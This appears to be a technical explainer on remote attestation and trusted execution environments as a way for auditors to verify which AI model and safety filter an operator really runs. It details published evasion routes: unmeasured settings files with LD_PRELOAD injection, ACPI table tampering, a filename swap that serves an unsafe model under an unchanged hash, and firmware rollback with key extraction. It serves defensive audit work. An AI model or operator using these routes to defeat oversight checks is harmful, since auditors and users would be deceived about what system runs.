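# Remote attestation of AI workloads: what a hardware-signed report proves, and why it proves less when the operator controls the keys

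## Checking a computer that someone else runs

In remote attestation, a processor signs a statement about the software it has started, so that someone elsewhere can check what the machine is running. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of the procedure, gives the example of a bank whose computers interact only with systems known to be in a good state. A newer use is checking claims about AI services. For example, an AI company might tell an auditor that one approved model answers every request to its service, and that every request first passes through an approved safety filter. The auditor cannot enter the data centre, and the company's logs are not independent evidence because its own software wrote them.

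Sokolov (2026) explains in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that if the company quietly swaps the model or disables the filter, its logs can still be complete and correctly signed but describe a system other than the one that ran. A contract gives the auditor a remedy only after someone catches the company breaking it. Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that two million test prompts from the security company Dragos had revealed AI providers ignoring settings that forbade them to retain data, as well as three providers that had suffered breaches.

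### The parties

The operator is whoever runs the machines, here the AI company. It wants to pass the audit, keep its code and its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret, and hold down the cost of each answer, which gives it a motive to serve a cheaper model or skip the filter. The customer either sends requests to the service or rents machines from the operator and runs its own software on them. In both cases, it doesn't want the operator to access its data. The manufacturer, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, makes the processor and certifies the keys inside it. Its reputation depends on the reports being trustworthy, but its revenue comes from the companies that buy chips, with very little from auditors. The verifier checks a report and issues a verdict. Several of the other parties could do this job, and it matters a good deal which one does.

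The auditor relies on the verdict to judge the operator. The auditor and the customer both have reason to distrust the operator, but their wishes can conflict because the customer wants nobody to read the prompts and the auditor wants to know what happens to them. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that the two are compatible if the auditor checks the process without reading the conversations. The auditor would confirm that the serving software sends every request through the filter and writes a log entry, but would never see a prompt.

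### Hash, signature, certificate and nonce

Suppose the company's safety filter reads a settings file containing one line, "filter=on", and the auditor wants to know whether a remote machine loaded this file.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. If the approved file's hash begins 9f3a and the hash of the version with "filter=off" begins 41d7, an auditor who knows the approved hash can recognise the approved file by its hash alone. But an operator whose machine loaded the other file can still send the auditor the approved hash.

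The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a digital signature from the private key and the message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if a single bit of the message has changed or if a different private key made the signature. An auditor who receives "9f3a" with a valid signature therefore learns that somebody or something with access to the private key signed that string. The auditor can't tell from the signature whether a chip computed the hash from the file it had loaded or an employee with a copy of the key typed the hash in.

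So the auditor needs a reason to think that the key sits in a chip. The manufacturer can provide one with a certificate, a signed statement about a key, in this case that a given public key belongs to one of its genuine processors. The manufacturer usually signs a certificate for an intermediate key with its root key, then uses the intermediate key to sign a certificate for the chip's key. The auditor follows this chain back to a key it has already decided to accept, which Birkholz and colleagues call a trust anchor. It must also check whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain.

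The operator could still save a genuine signed report from a month when the filter was on and send it again after switching the filter off. To prevent this, the auditor first sends a nonce, a fresh random number such as 582913, and the chip signs the hash and the nonce together as one message, "9f3a, 582913". Last month's report contains a different number, so the auditor rejects it. The nonce proves only that the chip signed the report after the auditor sent the number, and the machine may have recorded the hash long before that, at start-up.

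Sokolov tested most of these checks in a small experiment on an emulated Trusted Platform Module, a security component that stores hashes of the software a computer loads and signs them on request. One of its registers held a stand-in for the hash of an AI model. A report on the correct state with a fresh nonce passed. When Sokolov put a different model hash in the register, the signature was still valid, but the hash no longer matched the expected value and the check failed. An old report sent in answer to a new nonce also failed. Finally, Sokolov attached a forged record of an AI agent's action to a genuine report, and the check rejected it because the signature also covered a hash of the true record. The experiment had no certificate chain. It ran entirely in software on one workstation, so it is evidence that the checks work together, but it didn't test how well a real chip protects its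 key.

### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary rented server, a program called the hypervisor divides the machine into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The operator controls the hypervisor, which manages the virtual machines' memory and can therefore read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that prevents this access. The processor blocks other software, including the operating system and hypervisor, from the TEE's memory. In common designs, it also encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, using keys that no software on the machine can read. Gloria Z notes that the hypervisor still allocates memory, disk space and devices. It can read the memory's contents only in encrypted form, but it can still observe the pattern of a program's reads and writes.

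The third function is to produce a signed report. As the TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash of what it loads, called the measurement. On request, the processor puts the measurement and details of its own hardware and firmware into an attestation report, which Intel calls a quote. It signs the report with an attestation key whose certificate chains back to the manufacturer.

Without that report, isolation would be worth little to a customer, because the hardware protects a program that leaks data just as well as one that keeps it private. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs a personal AI agent in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE. The owner checks the report and finds the right software. But the agent sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude, which runs elsewhere, so the owner has privacy from Amazon but not from Anthropic, even though the enclave is working as designed.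 The owner has to read the program to learn where the data goes, and the report confirms that this program, unaltered, is the one that started.

Early TEEs protected single programs. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) runs one application in a protected region called an enclave and treats the operating system outside it as untrusted. SGX was a poor fit for large AI models because its memory limits were tight and developers had to write software specially for the enclave. Two later designs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. These confidential virtual machines can run existing software with few changes, and Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent them out. They are harder to check, however, because the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for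 the report to be true, now includes a whole operating system kernel. For large models, it must also include the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic, and these produce their own reports.

### The roles and messages of RFC 9334

Each manufacturer has its own report format and its own names for the parts. RFC 9334 offers a shared vocabulary for all of them. People often refer to it as the internet standard for remote attestation, although by its own classification it is an informational document outside the standards track, and it prescribes no data format. It defines roles, and the messages that pass between them. For the AI company's audit they would look like this:

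| Role | Who fills it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The confidential virtual machine on the operator's hardware | Evidence: the attestation report |
| Endorser | The manufacturer | Endorsements: signed statements that the chip's key is genuine and that the chip measures and signs properly |
| Reference value provider | Whoever supplies the hashes of the approved software | Reference values: the measurements to expect |
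| Verifier | The auditor, the manufacturer, the operator or an outside firm | Attestation result: a signed verdict on the evidence |
| Relying party | The auditor | A decision, such as whether to accept the company's statement |

In the example of the settings file, the evidence is the signed "9f3a, 582913", the endorsement is the certificate for the chip's key, and the reference value is the 9f3a that the verifier expected. The verifier checks the signature, compares the values under a set of rules called an appraisal policy, and issues a result, which may be a yes or no or a longer list of findings. The relying party then applies its own policy to the result. This arrangement saves the relying party a lot of work, because it needs to recognise only the verifier's signature, while the verifier handles every chip maker's formats and keys. It also concentrates power, and Birkholz and colleagues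 warn that an attacker who can change the policies, endorsements or reference values compromises the whole process, even if the chip is sound.

Sokolov sees the main benefit of the RFC 9334 architecture as its separation of roles: the party that appraises the measurements is separate from both the machine that produces them and the party that acts on the verdict. In a self-report, all three are the same. However, RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, allows one entity to take on any combination of roles and leaves implementers to work out whether the security still holds. An operator that owns the attester, supplies the reference values and runs the verifier would still fit the architecture.

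The messages can travel by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result, which it can store and show to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the result directly. The relying party and the verifier can also run on the same machine, which makes forwarding unnecessary.

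The passport model is convenient for a company that serves millions of users, because it can use one result for many of them. An auditor has reasons to prefer the background-check model. In the passport model, the auditor receives the verdict through the operator's machine. The verifier's signature prevents the machine from altering the verdict, but the auditor may never see the evidence behind it, and needs a second nonce or some other mechanism to be sure the verdict is recent. In the background-check model, the auditor receives the evidence, and so can keep a copy and have a second verifier check it.

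### Protecting a customer and auditing an operator

RFC 9334 covers many uses of remote attestation, from admitting laptops to an office network to logging people in with a fingerprint. In the cloud, manufacturers and hosts developed TEEs mainly for a customer who wants to use a host's machines without having to trust the host. In the simplest case, the customer wrote the program, so it knows which measurement to expect. It also holds the data and can withhold the decryption key until the report passes, so it loses only time if the check fails. According to Gloria Z, the original designs were aimed mostly at attacks through software, such as those by a system administrator with full privileges. The customer can ordinarily count on the host's cameras and locked cages to guard against a rogue employee who tampers with the chip itself, and a host that sells confidential computing has a commercial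 reason to keep them working.

An auditor can ask for a report, check it, and review the code it identifies, just as the customer's software does. But the operator wrote the program under audit, and unless the auditor can inspect and rebuild it, only the operator can say what a given measurement stands for. Unlike the customer, the auditor has no data to withhold. The requests come from other people, and a good report from one machine doesn't show whether some of them went to another. The operator, who is the party under suspicion, also controls the cameras and cages around the machines.

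That last change matters most for the hardware. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a machine on its own premises but not the same machine on someone else's. They do expect some devices to resist the people who hold them, and say that a mobile phone's user, for instance, must often be unable to extract its attestation key. In an audit, a server in a building that the operator controls must resist the operator in the same way, and the operator is a company with far more money and skill than a phone's owner.

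Sokolov compares hardware attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators trust because someone other than the airline built and sealed it, and an outsider also opens it. A processor in the AI company's data centre meets the first condition, since Intel or AMD made it, but not the second while it stays in the hands of the company whose statement the auditor wants to test.

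## Measurement: what the hash in a report covers

The measurement in an attestation report is a hash of the software and settings loaded into the TEE. One hash was enough for the safety filter's settings file, but a confidential virtual machine starts from several pieces of software, each of which loads the next. The hardware must therefore combine many hashes into one value that nobody can rewrite later.

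### Extending a register

Security hardware keeps this value in a register, a small store that software cannot set to a value of its choice. The register starts at a known value, usually zero. Before a component runs, the hardware or the software that loads it computes the component's hash, also called its digest, and extends the register:

new register = Hash(old register followed by digest of the next component)

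The register's final value depends on the order in which components load as well as their content. A toy hash on small numbers shows this. Let H(a, b) = (31a + 17b + 5) mod 97, where a is the register's old value, b is the new digest and "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the machine loads a component with digest 12 and then one with digest 40. The register goes from 0 to H(0, 12) = 209 mod 97 = 15, and then to H(15, 40) = 1150 mod 97 = 83. In the opposite order, it goes from 0 to H(0, 40) = 685 mod 97 = 6, and then to H(6, 12) = 395 mod 97 = 7.

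Cheating is easy in the toy example because it has only 97 possible values, and digests 13 and then 9 also give 83. AMD and Intel use SHA-384, which has 2^384 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second sequence that ends at the same value. A program that loads late in start-up also can't erase the record of what came before it, because it can only extend the register.

A verifier who receives 83 can't tell that the digests were 12 and 40, so the machine also keeps a log of the digests in order. The log needs no separate protection, because the verifier replays it through the formula and rejects it if the result differs from the signed register. Phala, a company that hosts applications in TEEs, includes this replay in its verification steps.

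AMD's SEV-SNP builds its launch measurement in a similar way, one page of memory at a time. As Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, each step hashes the previous value together with a hash of the page's contents and the page's address, type and access permissions. The same code at a different address therefore gives a different measurement. In a typical Linux launch, the result covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small set of files the kernel needs while starting), the kernel's command line (a string of start-up options) and the processor's initial state. The measurement excludes the contents of a few pages. One holds keys the chip generates for each launch, and including them would change the measurement every time, even for the same software.

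That value stays fixed once the machine is running. Intel's TDX also has a fixed launch measurement, which covers the firmware according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, and adds registers that software can extend in later stages. Systems use these registers differently. Phala's documentation for machines on Google's cloud lists the kernel in register 0, while COCOON's *TDX and Guest Images*, from a network that runs AI workloads in TEEs, lists it in register 1. A verifier therefore needs the layout to interpret the values.

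The later stages also depend on the earlier ones to keep an accurate record. Tampered firmware could record the hash of an approved kernel and then start a different one. The firmware's own hash would reveal the change, but only to a verifier that knows the hash of the untampered version.

On Google's AMD machines, the chip signs the launch measurement, but a virtual Trusted Platform Module, a software version of the security component that Sokolov emulated, records the kernel and everything after it in its registers. Edgeless Systems' *Feature status of clouds* notes that Google's hypervisor manages this module and Amazon's manages its equivalent. An auditor checking the kernel and later stages therefore relies on the host's software as well as the chip.

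### From a hash to source code

An auditor needs a reference value to connect the number 83 to approved software. One version of a program can have several reference values. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes a signed list of reference values for each firmware release, with separate entries for machines that differ in memory or number of virtual processors. A mismatch may therefore occur only because the operator rented a bigger machine.

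Google also lets customers download the firmware as a binary, the compiled file the machine runs. Anyone can hash the binary and confirm that the hash matches. Working out what the binary does is much harder, and *Transparency has value* calls the work time-consuming and error-prone. Its author, deeglaze, is also the main author of Google's tool for signing these reference values.

The signature also identifies who released the binary. In *Open source OVMF binaries*, a Google Cloud forum thread from 2025 or earlier, a user asked whether Google published source code from which customers could rebuild the firmware. The accepted answer began "Not currently." When the user asked whether customers must ultimately trust Google's binaries, the reply was that a signed release had at least passed Google's internal checks, and so was not a one-off that could be part of a targeted attack. This helps,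 but the customer still has to trust the host for a component that runs inside the TEE. *SNPGuard* (2024) makes the same complaint about Microsoft's closed-source attestation software. Edgeless Systems lists Amazon's firmware as open source and reproducible, and Google's and Microsoft's as closed, though Microsoft has announced an open-source replacement.

An auditor can read source code, but the operator might publish one program and compile another. In *Reproducible builds for confidential computing* (2024), a talk at the FOSDEM software conference, Malte Poll and Paul Meyer point out that any software vendor the verifier trusts could supply the reference value of a malicious binary, and the attestation would then succeed. They argue that reference values should be a function of the source code alone, so that anyone can compute them.

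An auditor can match the hash to source code only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Many ordinary builds aren't reproducible because the compiler inserts the time or a random value, or because the result depends on a file that the instructions don't mention. If an auditor rebuilds such a program and gets a different hash, they can't tell whether a timestamp or a back door caused the difference. A list of the program's components doesn't solve the problem, because a builder can publish an innocuous list while injecting malware, as Lebon (2026) observes in *Reproducible builds in Project Hummingbird*.

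A small change to one program could have let a malicious file pass a hash check in WhatsApp's Private Processing. Meta built the system to run AI features such as message summaries in TEEs, so that not even Meta or WhatsApp can read the messages (*Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp*, 2025). It hired the security company Trail of Bits to audit the system before launch. The audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), describes how one engineer could have replaced a start-up program with a version that compared only the first 4 of the 32 bytes in certain hashes. The altered program would have behaved normally in tests and entered the public record as part of a legitimate update. The engineer could then have tried variants of a malicious start-up file until one matched in those 4 bytes. This takes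 about four billion attempts, which is feasible, whereas matching all 32 bytes is not. Meta has since automated its builds and tightened its controls on binaries, but at the time of the final review outsiders still couldn't fully reproduce the images.

Reproducibility is also hard to maintain. deeglaze expects it to break whenever a compiler or a dependency changes, and proposes relying instead on a trusted builder, a service that compiles the source and signs a statement linking it to the resulting binary. The service could run in a TEE and produce attestation reports about its own tools. The auditor would no longer have to rebuild anything, but would have to trust the builder and whoever checks the builder's reports. The auditor needs less of that trust if an independent party can reproduce the build.

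The operator could still keep a second build that no reviewer ever sees. A transparency log is meant to prevent this. It is a public list where entries can be added but not removed, and the verifier accepts a measurement only if it is on the list, so the operator can't use a build without leaving a permanent trace. Tinfoil, a company that serves AI models from TEEs, says that its log proves which binary its build process produced, but that an auditor must rebuild the binary to confirm that it matches the published source.

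A log also helps only if the verifier checks it properly. WhatsApp's app requires a signed proof from Cloudflare that a measurement is in the log. But Hess and colleagues found that the app didn't check which of Meta's several logs the proof came from, so an insider could have entered a malicious build in an unmonitored test log. The proofs also never expired, which would have let an insider bring back an old version with a known flaw. Meta fixed both problems, and proofs for the virtual machines now expire after three weeks. The scheme still relies on Cloudflare to be honest, though Meta replied that two separate parties would have to collude to defeat it.

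Even when this kind of log works, malicious code will probably be found, but not immediately. The auditors judged WhatsApp's system by a standard of "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run for a while as long as somebody is likely to find it. That may deter a company that fears exposure, but an auditor who must approve a particular build needs to have it examined first.

### Inputs that the measurement misses

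Even with perfect reference values, a verifier will miss anything that reaches the software without being hashed. In February 2025, six consultants looked for such gaps in WhatsApp's system, with full access to the source code and the deployed machines. They assumed the attacker was a Meta insider. They reported 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Two of those eight involved inputs that the host could change without altering the measurement.

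One unmeasured input was a settings file on a disk that the host gave each confidential virtual machine. The disk also held other configuration files, certificates and log proofs, and none of its contents went into the measurement. The settings file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read as they start. In Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD names a library that a program must load before its own libraries. An insider could have added LD_PRELOAD to the file and put a malicious library on the same disk, disguised as a log proof called evil.json. The library would have run with full privileges inside the virtual machine and could have copied out users' messages. Phones would have accepted the machine's report because its measurement would not have changed.

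The other was a set of ACPI tables, which the hypervisor supplies to describe the hardware to the operating system. These tables can include small programs that the kernel runs during start-up. Hess and colleagues wrote a table that described a fake device and stored the value DEADBEEF at a chosen memory address. They passed it in through the hypervisor, then read the value back from inside the virtual machine. An attacker could have used the same route to read or change protected memory, again without affecting the measurement.

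To fix the problem with the tables, Meta added the hash of the expected table to the launch measurement, along with a new start-up program that checks the table against that hash. To fix the problem with the environment variables, it made the virtual machine accept only a fixed set of them, with values of up to 50 letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends either measuring each input or treating it as potentially hostile.

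An auditor needs the measurement to cover any setting that affects compliance, even if no value of that setting could harm the machine. Restricting the values stops an insider from injecting code, which is what a WhatsApp user needs. But if a permitted variable turned a safety filter on or off, "off" would pass the check and the report would look the same either way.

Files can also change after the machine has started. One defence is dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that checks each block of a read-only disk against a hash as it reads the block. COCOON puts the hash for its main disk in the measured command line, so its measurement indirectly covers the whole disk. According to the Linux kernel documentation, dm-verity has an option that saves time by checking each block only on the first read, but with that option it won't detect tampering while the machine is running. dm-verity also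 doesn't help with disks that the software must write to. COCOON supplies its run-time settings separately from the measured image, so an auditor would need to find out what those settings can change.

Model weights usually load from disk after launch, so the launch measurement doesn't cover them unless the designer arranges otherwise. WhatsApp's system checked its weights against the log, but Hess and colleagues found that the main service could start even if this check had failed, and that the file format Meta used for weights could contain executable code. Meta changed the service to start only if the check succeeds and moved to software that doesn't load that format.

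By the end of the review, Meta had fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. The remaining eight were of low or informational severity. The audit is good evidence that such gaps occur in a serious system built by a well-resourced company. The consultants needed the source code and the machines to find them. A verifier looking only at the reports would have seen valid signatures and the expected measurements throughout.

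### Measuring the settings as well

Tinfoil's design includes settings in the measurement. Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes a single configuration file that lists the programs to run, the version of the virtual machine, its resources and a hash of the model's weights. Tinfoil puts the SHA-256 hash of this file in the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers. As the machine starts, measured code hashes the copy of the file on disk and compares the result with the hash in the command line.

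The report covers the configuration file's expected hash and the code that enforces it, although the processor never hashes the file directly. Tinfoil (2026) uses the same method to cover weights that load later. The company publishes the configuration file on GitHub, where an automated process calculates the expected measurement and records it in a public log. Changing a setting in the file therefore requires a new release with a new measurement.

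Some inputs are still not measured. Tinfoil's ordinary servers send an unmeasured list of machine addresses to its router, a program in its own TEE that forwards requests. The router's measured code specifies which published software may serve each model, and the router checks every machine against that specification. A false address might therefore interrupt the service, but it shouldn't introduce different software. Customers can also attach writable encrypted disks. The measurement doesn't cover their contents, and the host could restore an older copy. This is Tinfoil's own description of its system, although the company has published the security-critical code for others to check.

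### The same program with different settings

Suppose two machines run the same program, one with "filter=on" and the other with "filter=off". In the toy hash, the program's digest is 12 and the digests of the two settings files are 40 and 41. If the settings file arrives on an unmeasured disk, both registers end at 15 and the auditor can't tell the machines apart. If the start-up code also extends the register with the settings file, the first machine ends at 83 and the second at 3.

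With Tinfoil's method, an operator who swaps the file but leaves the command line alone fails the check at start-up, and one who changes both gets a new measurement that the verifier won't recognise. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* recommends that any setting relevant to policy should change the measurement, and that someone should approve the new value before the machine receives its production keys. Somebody still has to decide which settings are relevant to policy. If the operator has classed the file containing the filter's sensitivity as routine, they could set the sensitivity so low that the filter blocks nothing and still report 83.

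### Two models with the same weight hash

A hash can also cover the right files but leave out their names, even when the names determine which file the server loads. Suppose the approved folder contains the safety-trained model in "model.bin" and an older version without safety training in "spare.bin", and the server loads whichever file is named "model.bin". The system hashes each file's contents, arranges the digests in alphabetical order of filename, and hashes the sequence. If the safety-trained weights have digest 12 and the older ones 40, the folder's hash is 83.

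Now the operator renames the safety-trained file "backup.bin" and the older one "model.bin". Sorted by filename, the contents are still 12 and then 40, so the hash is still 83, but the server loads the older model. SHA-384's collision resistance would not help, because the hash function receives the same input before and after the renaming.

Hess and colleagues found this flaw in how WhatsApp's system hashed its folders of weights and prompts. They recommended packing each folder into a single archive that preserves the filenames, then hashing the archive. The audit's summary counts the problem as resolved, but the finding itself and the detailed review of fixes list it as unresolved. Meta replied that these folders can't introduce unmeasured code, and that its code reviews and access controls make the attack harder. That partly addresses a user's worry about leaked messages, but an auditor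 who wants to know which model is answering would care about the swap even if it introduced no code.

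## The manufacturer's key: how a chip signs and why the signature is believed

Suppose the measurement covers everything the auditor cares about, and a report arrives with the value 83 and the auditor's nonce, 582913. Any employee of the operator could have typed those two numbers. The auditor believes them because the report is signed with a key that AMD or Intel has certified. The two companies certify keys differently, and NVIDIA's GPUs have their own certificate chain.

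### AMD: a key made from the chip and its firmware

An AMD server processor contains a second, much smaller processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which runs its own firmware and starts before the main cores. The operator's software runs on the main cores and can't read the Secure Processor's internal state. AMD fuses a different secret into each chip during manufacturing. The chip derives its attestation key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), from this secret and its firmware versions. Two chips with identical firmware therefore have different keys, and a chip gets a new key when a security update raises its firmware version.

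To obtain a report, software in the confidential virtual machine sends the Secure Processor up to 64 bytes of its own choosing, such as a nonce. It encrypts the request, so the hypervisor that carries the message can't change it. The Secure Processor fills in the other fields and signs the whole. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) lists several dozen fields, of which these matter most to an auditor:

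| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Measurement | The launch measurement |
| Report data | The 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplied |
| Policy | Rules fixed at launch, including whether the operator may debug the virtual machine |
| Reported TCB | The firmware versions from which the chip derived the signing key |
| Platform info | Settings of the machine, such as whether it has checked its memory for duplicate addresses |
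| Chip ID | A number unique to the processor, or zero if the machine hides it |
| Signature | The VCEK's signature over all the other fields |

The auditor then needs a certificate for the VCEK. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a public server that supplies one for any chip ID and set of firmware versions. An intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key, signs the chip's certificate, and the AMD Root Key signs the SEV Key's certificate. Most product generations have their own SEV and root keys, whose certificates last 25 years, while a chip's certificate lasts seven. The server creates each chip certificate on request rather than storing it, and customers can request certificates for firmware that AMD hasn't released yet to prepare for the next update.

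### Intel: one enclave vouches for another

Intel splits the work among several pieces of software. As Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains, the confidential virtual machine first asks the processor for a local report, which contains its measurements and security settings. Only software on the same machine can check this report, so a remote auditor can't. The virtual machine passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small program that runs in an SGX enclave on the same host. The quoting enclave confirms that the report came from this machine and signs it with an attestation key, producing a signed version called the quote.

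The quoting enclave generates the attestation key itself, so the auditor needs evidence that the key belongs to a real quoting enclave. A second enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, provides this evidence. It checks that the quoting enclave is genuine and then signs the quoting enclave's public key with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), according to enclaive, a confidential computing company. Only enclaves that Intel has signed can use the PCK, which Intel describes as unique to the processor or machine and to the version of its hardware, firmware and provisioning software.

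Intel issues a certificate for the PCK from one of two intermediate authorities, both of which chain up to the Intel SGX Root CA certificate. Fortanix notes that this root also serves TDX, despite its name. The full chain runs from the quote through the attestation key, the PCK and the intermediate authority to the root.

An operator must register a server with Intel before anyone can verify the server's quotes. The start-up firmware prepares a file containing the server's platform keys, encrypted so that only Intel can read them. If the operator registers the server directly, Intel keeps those keys and uses them whenever it issues a new PCK certificate.

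### The verifier's checks

Any party can verify a report, and Google, in its security review of TDX 1.5, advises that customers who delegate the work to a service must still own the decision. The checks go in this order:

1. Chain. The verifier checks the report's signature and follows the certificates up to a root. It should already hold its own copy of the root certificate, because someone who controls the network could otherwise send a fake root with a matching chain beneath it. On AMD, the chip ID and firmware versions in the certificate must also match those in the report. On Intel, the quoting enclave must match the identity that Intel publishes for it.
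2. Revocation. The verifier looks for the certificates on the manufacturer's list of those it has withdrawn. Intel requires production users to work from a stored copy of its lists, which expires after 30 days, so a verifier may learn of a revocation up to a month late.
3. Firmware version. The verifier compares every component with the oldest version it will accept.
4. Debug flag. If the launch policy allows debugging, the hypervisor can read and change the virtual machine's memory. The measurement is the same with debugging on or off, so a verifier that skips this check could accept a report about the right program while the operator rewrites it.
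5. Measurement. The value must match a reference value, here 83.
6. Nonce. The report data must contain 582913, or a hash that covers it. On AMD, the hypervisor can also request a report about a virtual machine, but the Secure Processor then fills the report data with zeros, so the operator can't use this route to answer the auditor's nonce.

The third check is easy to get wrong. AMD packs the version numbers into a single 64-bit value, with the version of the processor's microcode (its internal, updatable instructions) in the highest byte and, on Milan and Genoa processors, the bootloader version in the lowest. Suppose the auditor requires at least microcode 200 and bootloader 4, and the machine has microcode 201 and bootloader 3. A verifier that compares the packed values as ordinary numbers will accept the machine, even though its bootloader is too old. The newer Turin processors use a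 different layout, so the verifier also has to identify the kind of chip.

### Why the key depends on the firmware version

In AMD's earlier SEV processors, the attestation key never changed. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains how an attacker could reinstall old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to extract the key, and sign reports listing the newest version. Installing the update afterwards didn't help, because the stolen key was still valid.

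SEV-SNP ties the key to the firmware version with a chain of hashes. Each firmware component has a security version number between 0 and 255. Starting from the fused secret, the chip hashes once for every step down from 255, so it hashes 246 times for version 9 and 247 times for version 8. Firmware at version 9 can hash its value once more to get the value for version 8, but going from 8 to 9 would require reversing a hash, which nobody knows a practical way to do. An attacker who breaks version 8 can therefore sign as version 8 or older, and a verifier that requires version 9 will reject the result. On the Milan processors that Shen and Qin studied, the chip repeats this procedure for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode, so an old version of any of them changes the final key.

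AMD deliberately lets a chip sign with the key for an older firmware version than the one it is running. After an update, an operator may need time to distribute certificates for the new key, so the hypervisor can tell the chip to keep signing with an older key. The operator can also install an update provisionally and go back to the previous version if something breaks. The firmware won't sign with the new key until the operator commits to the update. Both options let an operator make a machine look older than it is, but not newer.

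The protection lasts only until someone extracts the fused secret from the chip. When Shen and Qin told AMD that they had done this with first-generation SEV-SNP processors, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack relied on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. But firmware updates don't replace a fused secret, and anyone who has it can compute that chip's key for every firmware version, including future ones.

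### What "up to date" means

When somebody finds a flaw, the manufacturer has to fix it and verifiers have to stop accepting machines without the fix. Intel calls this process Trusted Computing Base Recovery. Intel publishes a new security level for each affected type of processor, with a date, in a signed file. The verifier compares the machine's versions with the file to determine the machine's status. A machine is up to date if it has the security updates Intel required as of that date. It may instead be out of date, or current but running with weaker settings than Intel recommends. An up-to-date machine can still have flaws that Intel hasn't found or hasn't announced.

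For AMD machines, Asad and colleagues leave the minimum version to the verifier, who therefore has to follow AMD's security bulletins and raise the minimum after each serious flaw.

Raising the minimum version withdraws trust from every machine that lacks an update. To withdraw trust from a single machine, the manufacturer needs to revoke that machine's certificate. Intel publishes lists of revoked PCK certificates. AMD also publishes a revocation list, but its specification gives every chip certificate the serial number zero, and lists in this standard format identify certificates by serial number. It's hard to see how AMD could use such a list to single out one chip. A verifier can keep its own list of chip IDs to reject, if the reports include them.

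### Slow withdrawal

A flaw can remain usable long after it becomes public. *SGX.Fail* found that after major flaws in SGX were disclosed, computer makers took between 37 and 329 days to release the BIOS updates that affected machines needed. Software companies then had to choose between accepting vulnerable machines and locking out customers who hadn't updated.

PowerDVD, a program that plays Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, accepted machines even when Intel's service marked them out of date. The researchers dumped its enclave's contents and could extract the keys that decrypt discs. Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its transactions private, stored the same secret in the enclave of every machine that validated them. The researchers registered a vulnerable computer for less than a dollar and extracted the secret, which could decrypt any transaction on the network. The flaw had been public since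 August 2022, but the fix wasn't due to be enforced until March or April 2023.

Genkin and Garman traced part of the problem to Intel's use of a single attestation service for everyone, when some users needed fixes enforced at once and others needed months to install them. Verifiers can now choose between "early" and "standard" schedules for Intel's security data, which are 12 months apart. A verifier that doesn't specify gets the standard one, and may therefore treat a machine as up to date for a year after the early data has marked it out of date. Intel allows grace periods because an immediate change could cut off a large share of a service's users. An auditor checking one AI company doesn't have that problem, so it can ask for the early data and give the operator its own deadline.

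The status is still Intel's judgement, and Intel can get it wrong. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a post on the company's support forum, Scott_R_Intel admitted that the early data had required a BIOS update on some machines when a microcode update should have been enough. Operators had reason to complain about that mistake, but they would have less reason to report a status that was too generous.

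Intel eventually stops assessing old processors for flaws. Starting with the next recovery, machines that use those processors can no longer get a positive status, however well the operator has maintained them.

### Four powers over a key

People say that somebody "has the key" when they may mean that this person can use it to sign, can read it out and copy it, can certify new keys like it, or possesses the machine that holds it. When everything works as designed, different parties have these powers:

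| Power | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Use the key to sign | The Secure Processor's firmware | The quoting enclave |
| Read the key out | Nobody at the data centre, though AMD can probably calculate it | Nobody at the data centre, though Intel can probably calculate the PCK of a directly registered machine |
| Certify new keys | AMD | Intel, and the provisioning certification enclave for attestation keys on its own machine |
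| Possess the machine | The operator | The operator |

The operator can get the key to sign a report by starting its own virtual machine, choosing the 64 bytes of report data and requesting the report. But the hardware fills in the measurement, so an operator that starts a program without the safety filter gets a genuine report with the wrong measurement. On an AMD machine, the operator can also switch signing off. The report then has zeros in place of the signature, which leaves the auditor with no evidence rather than false evidence.

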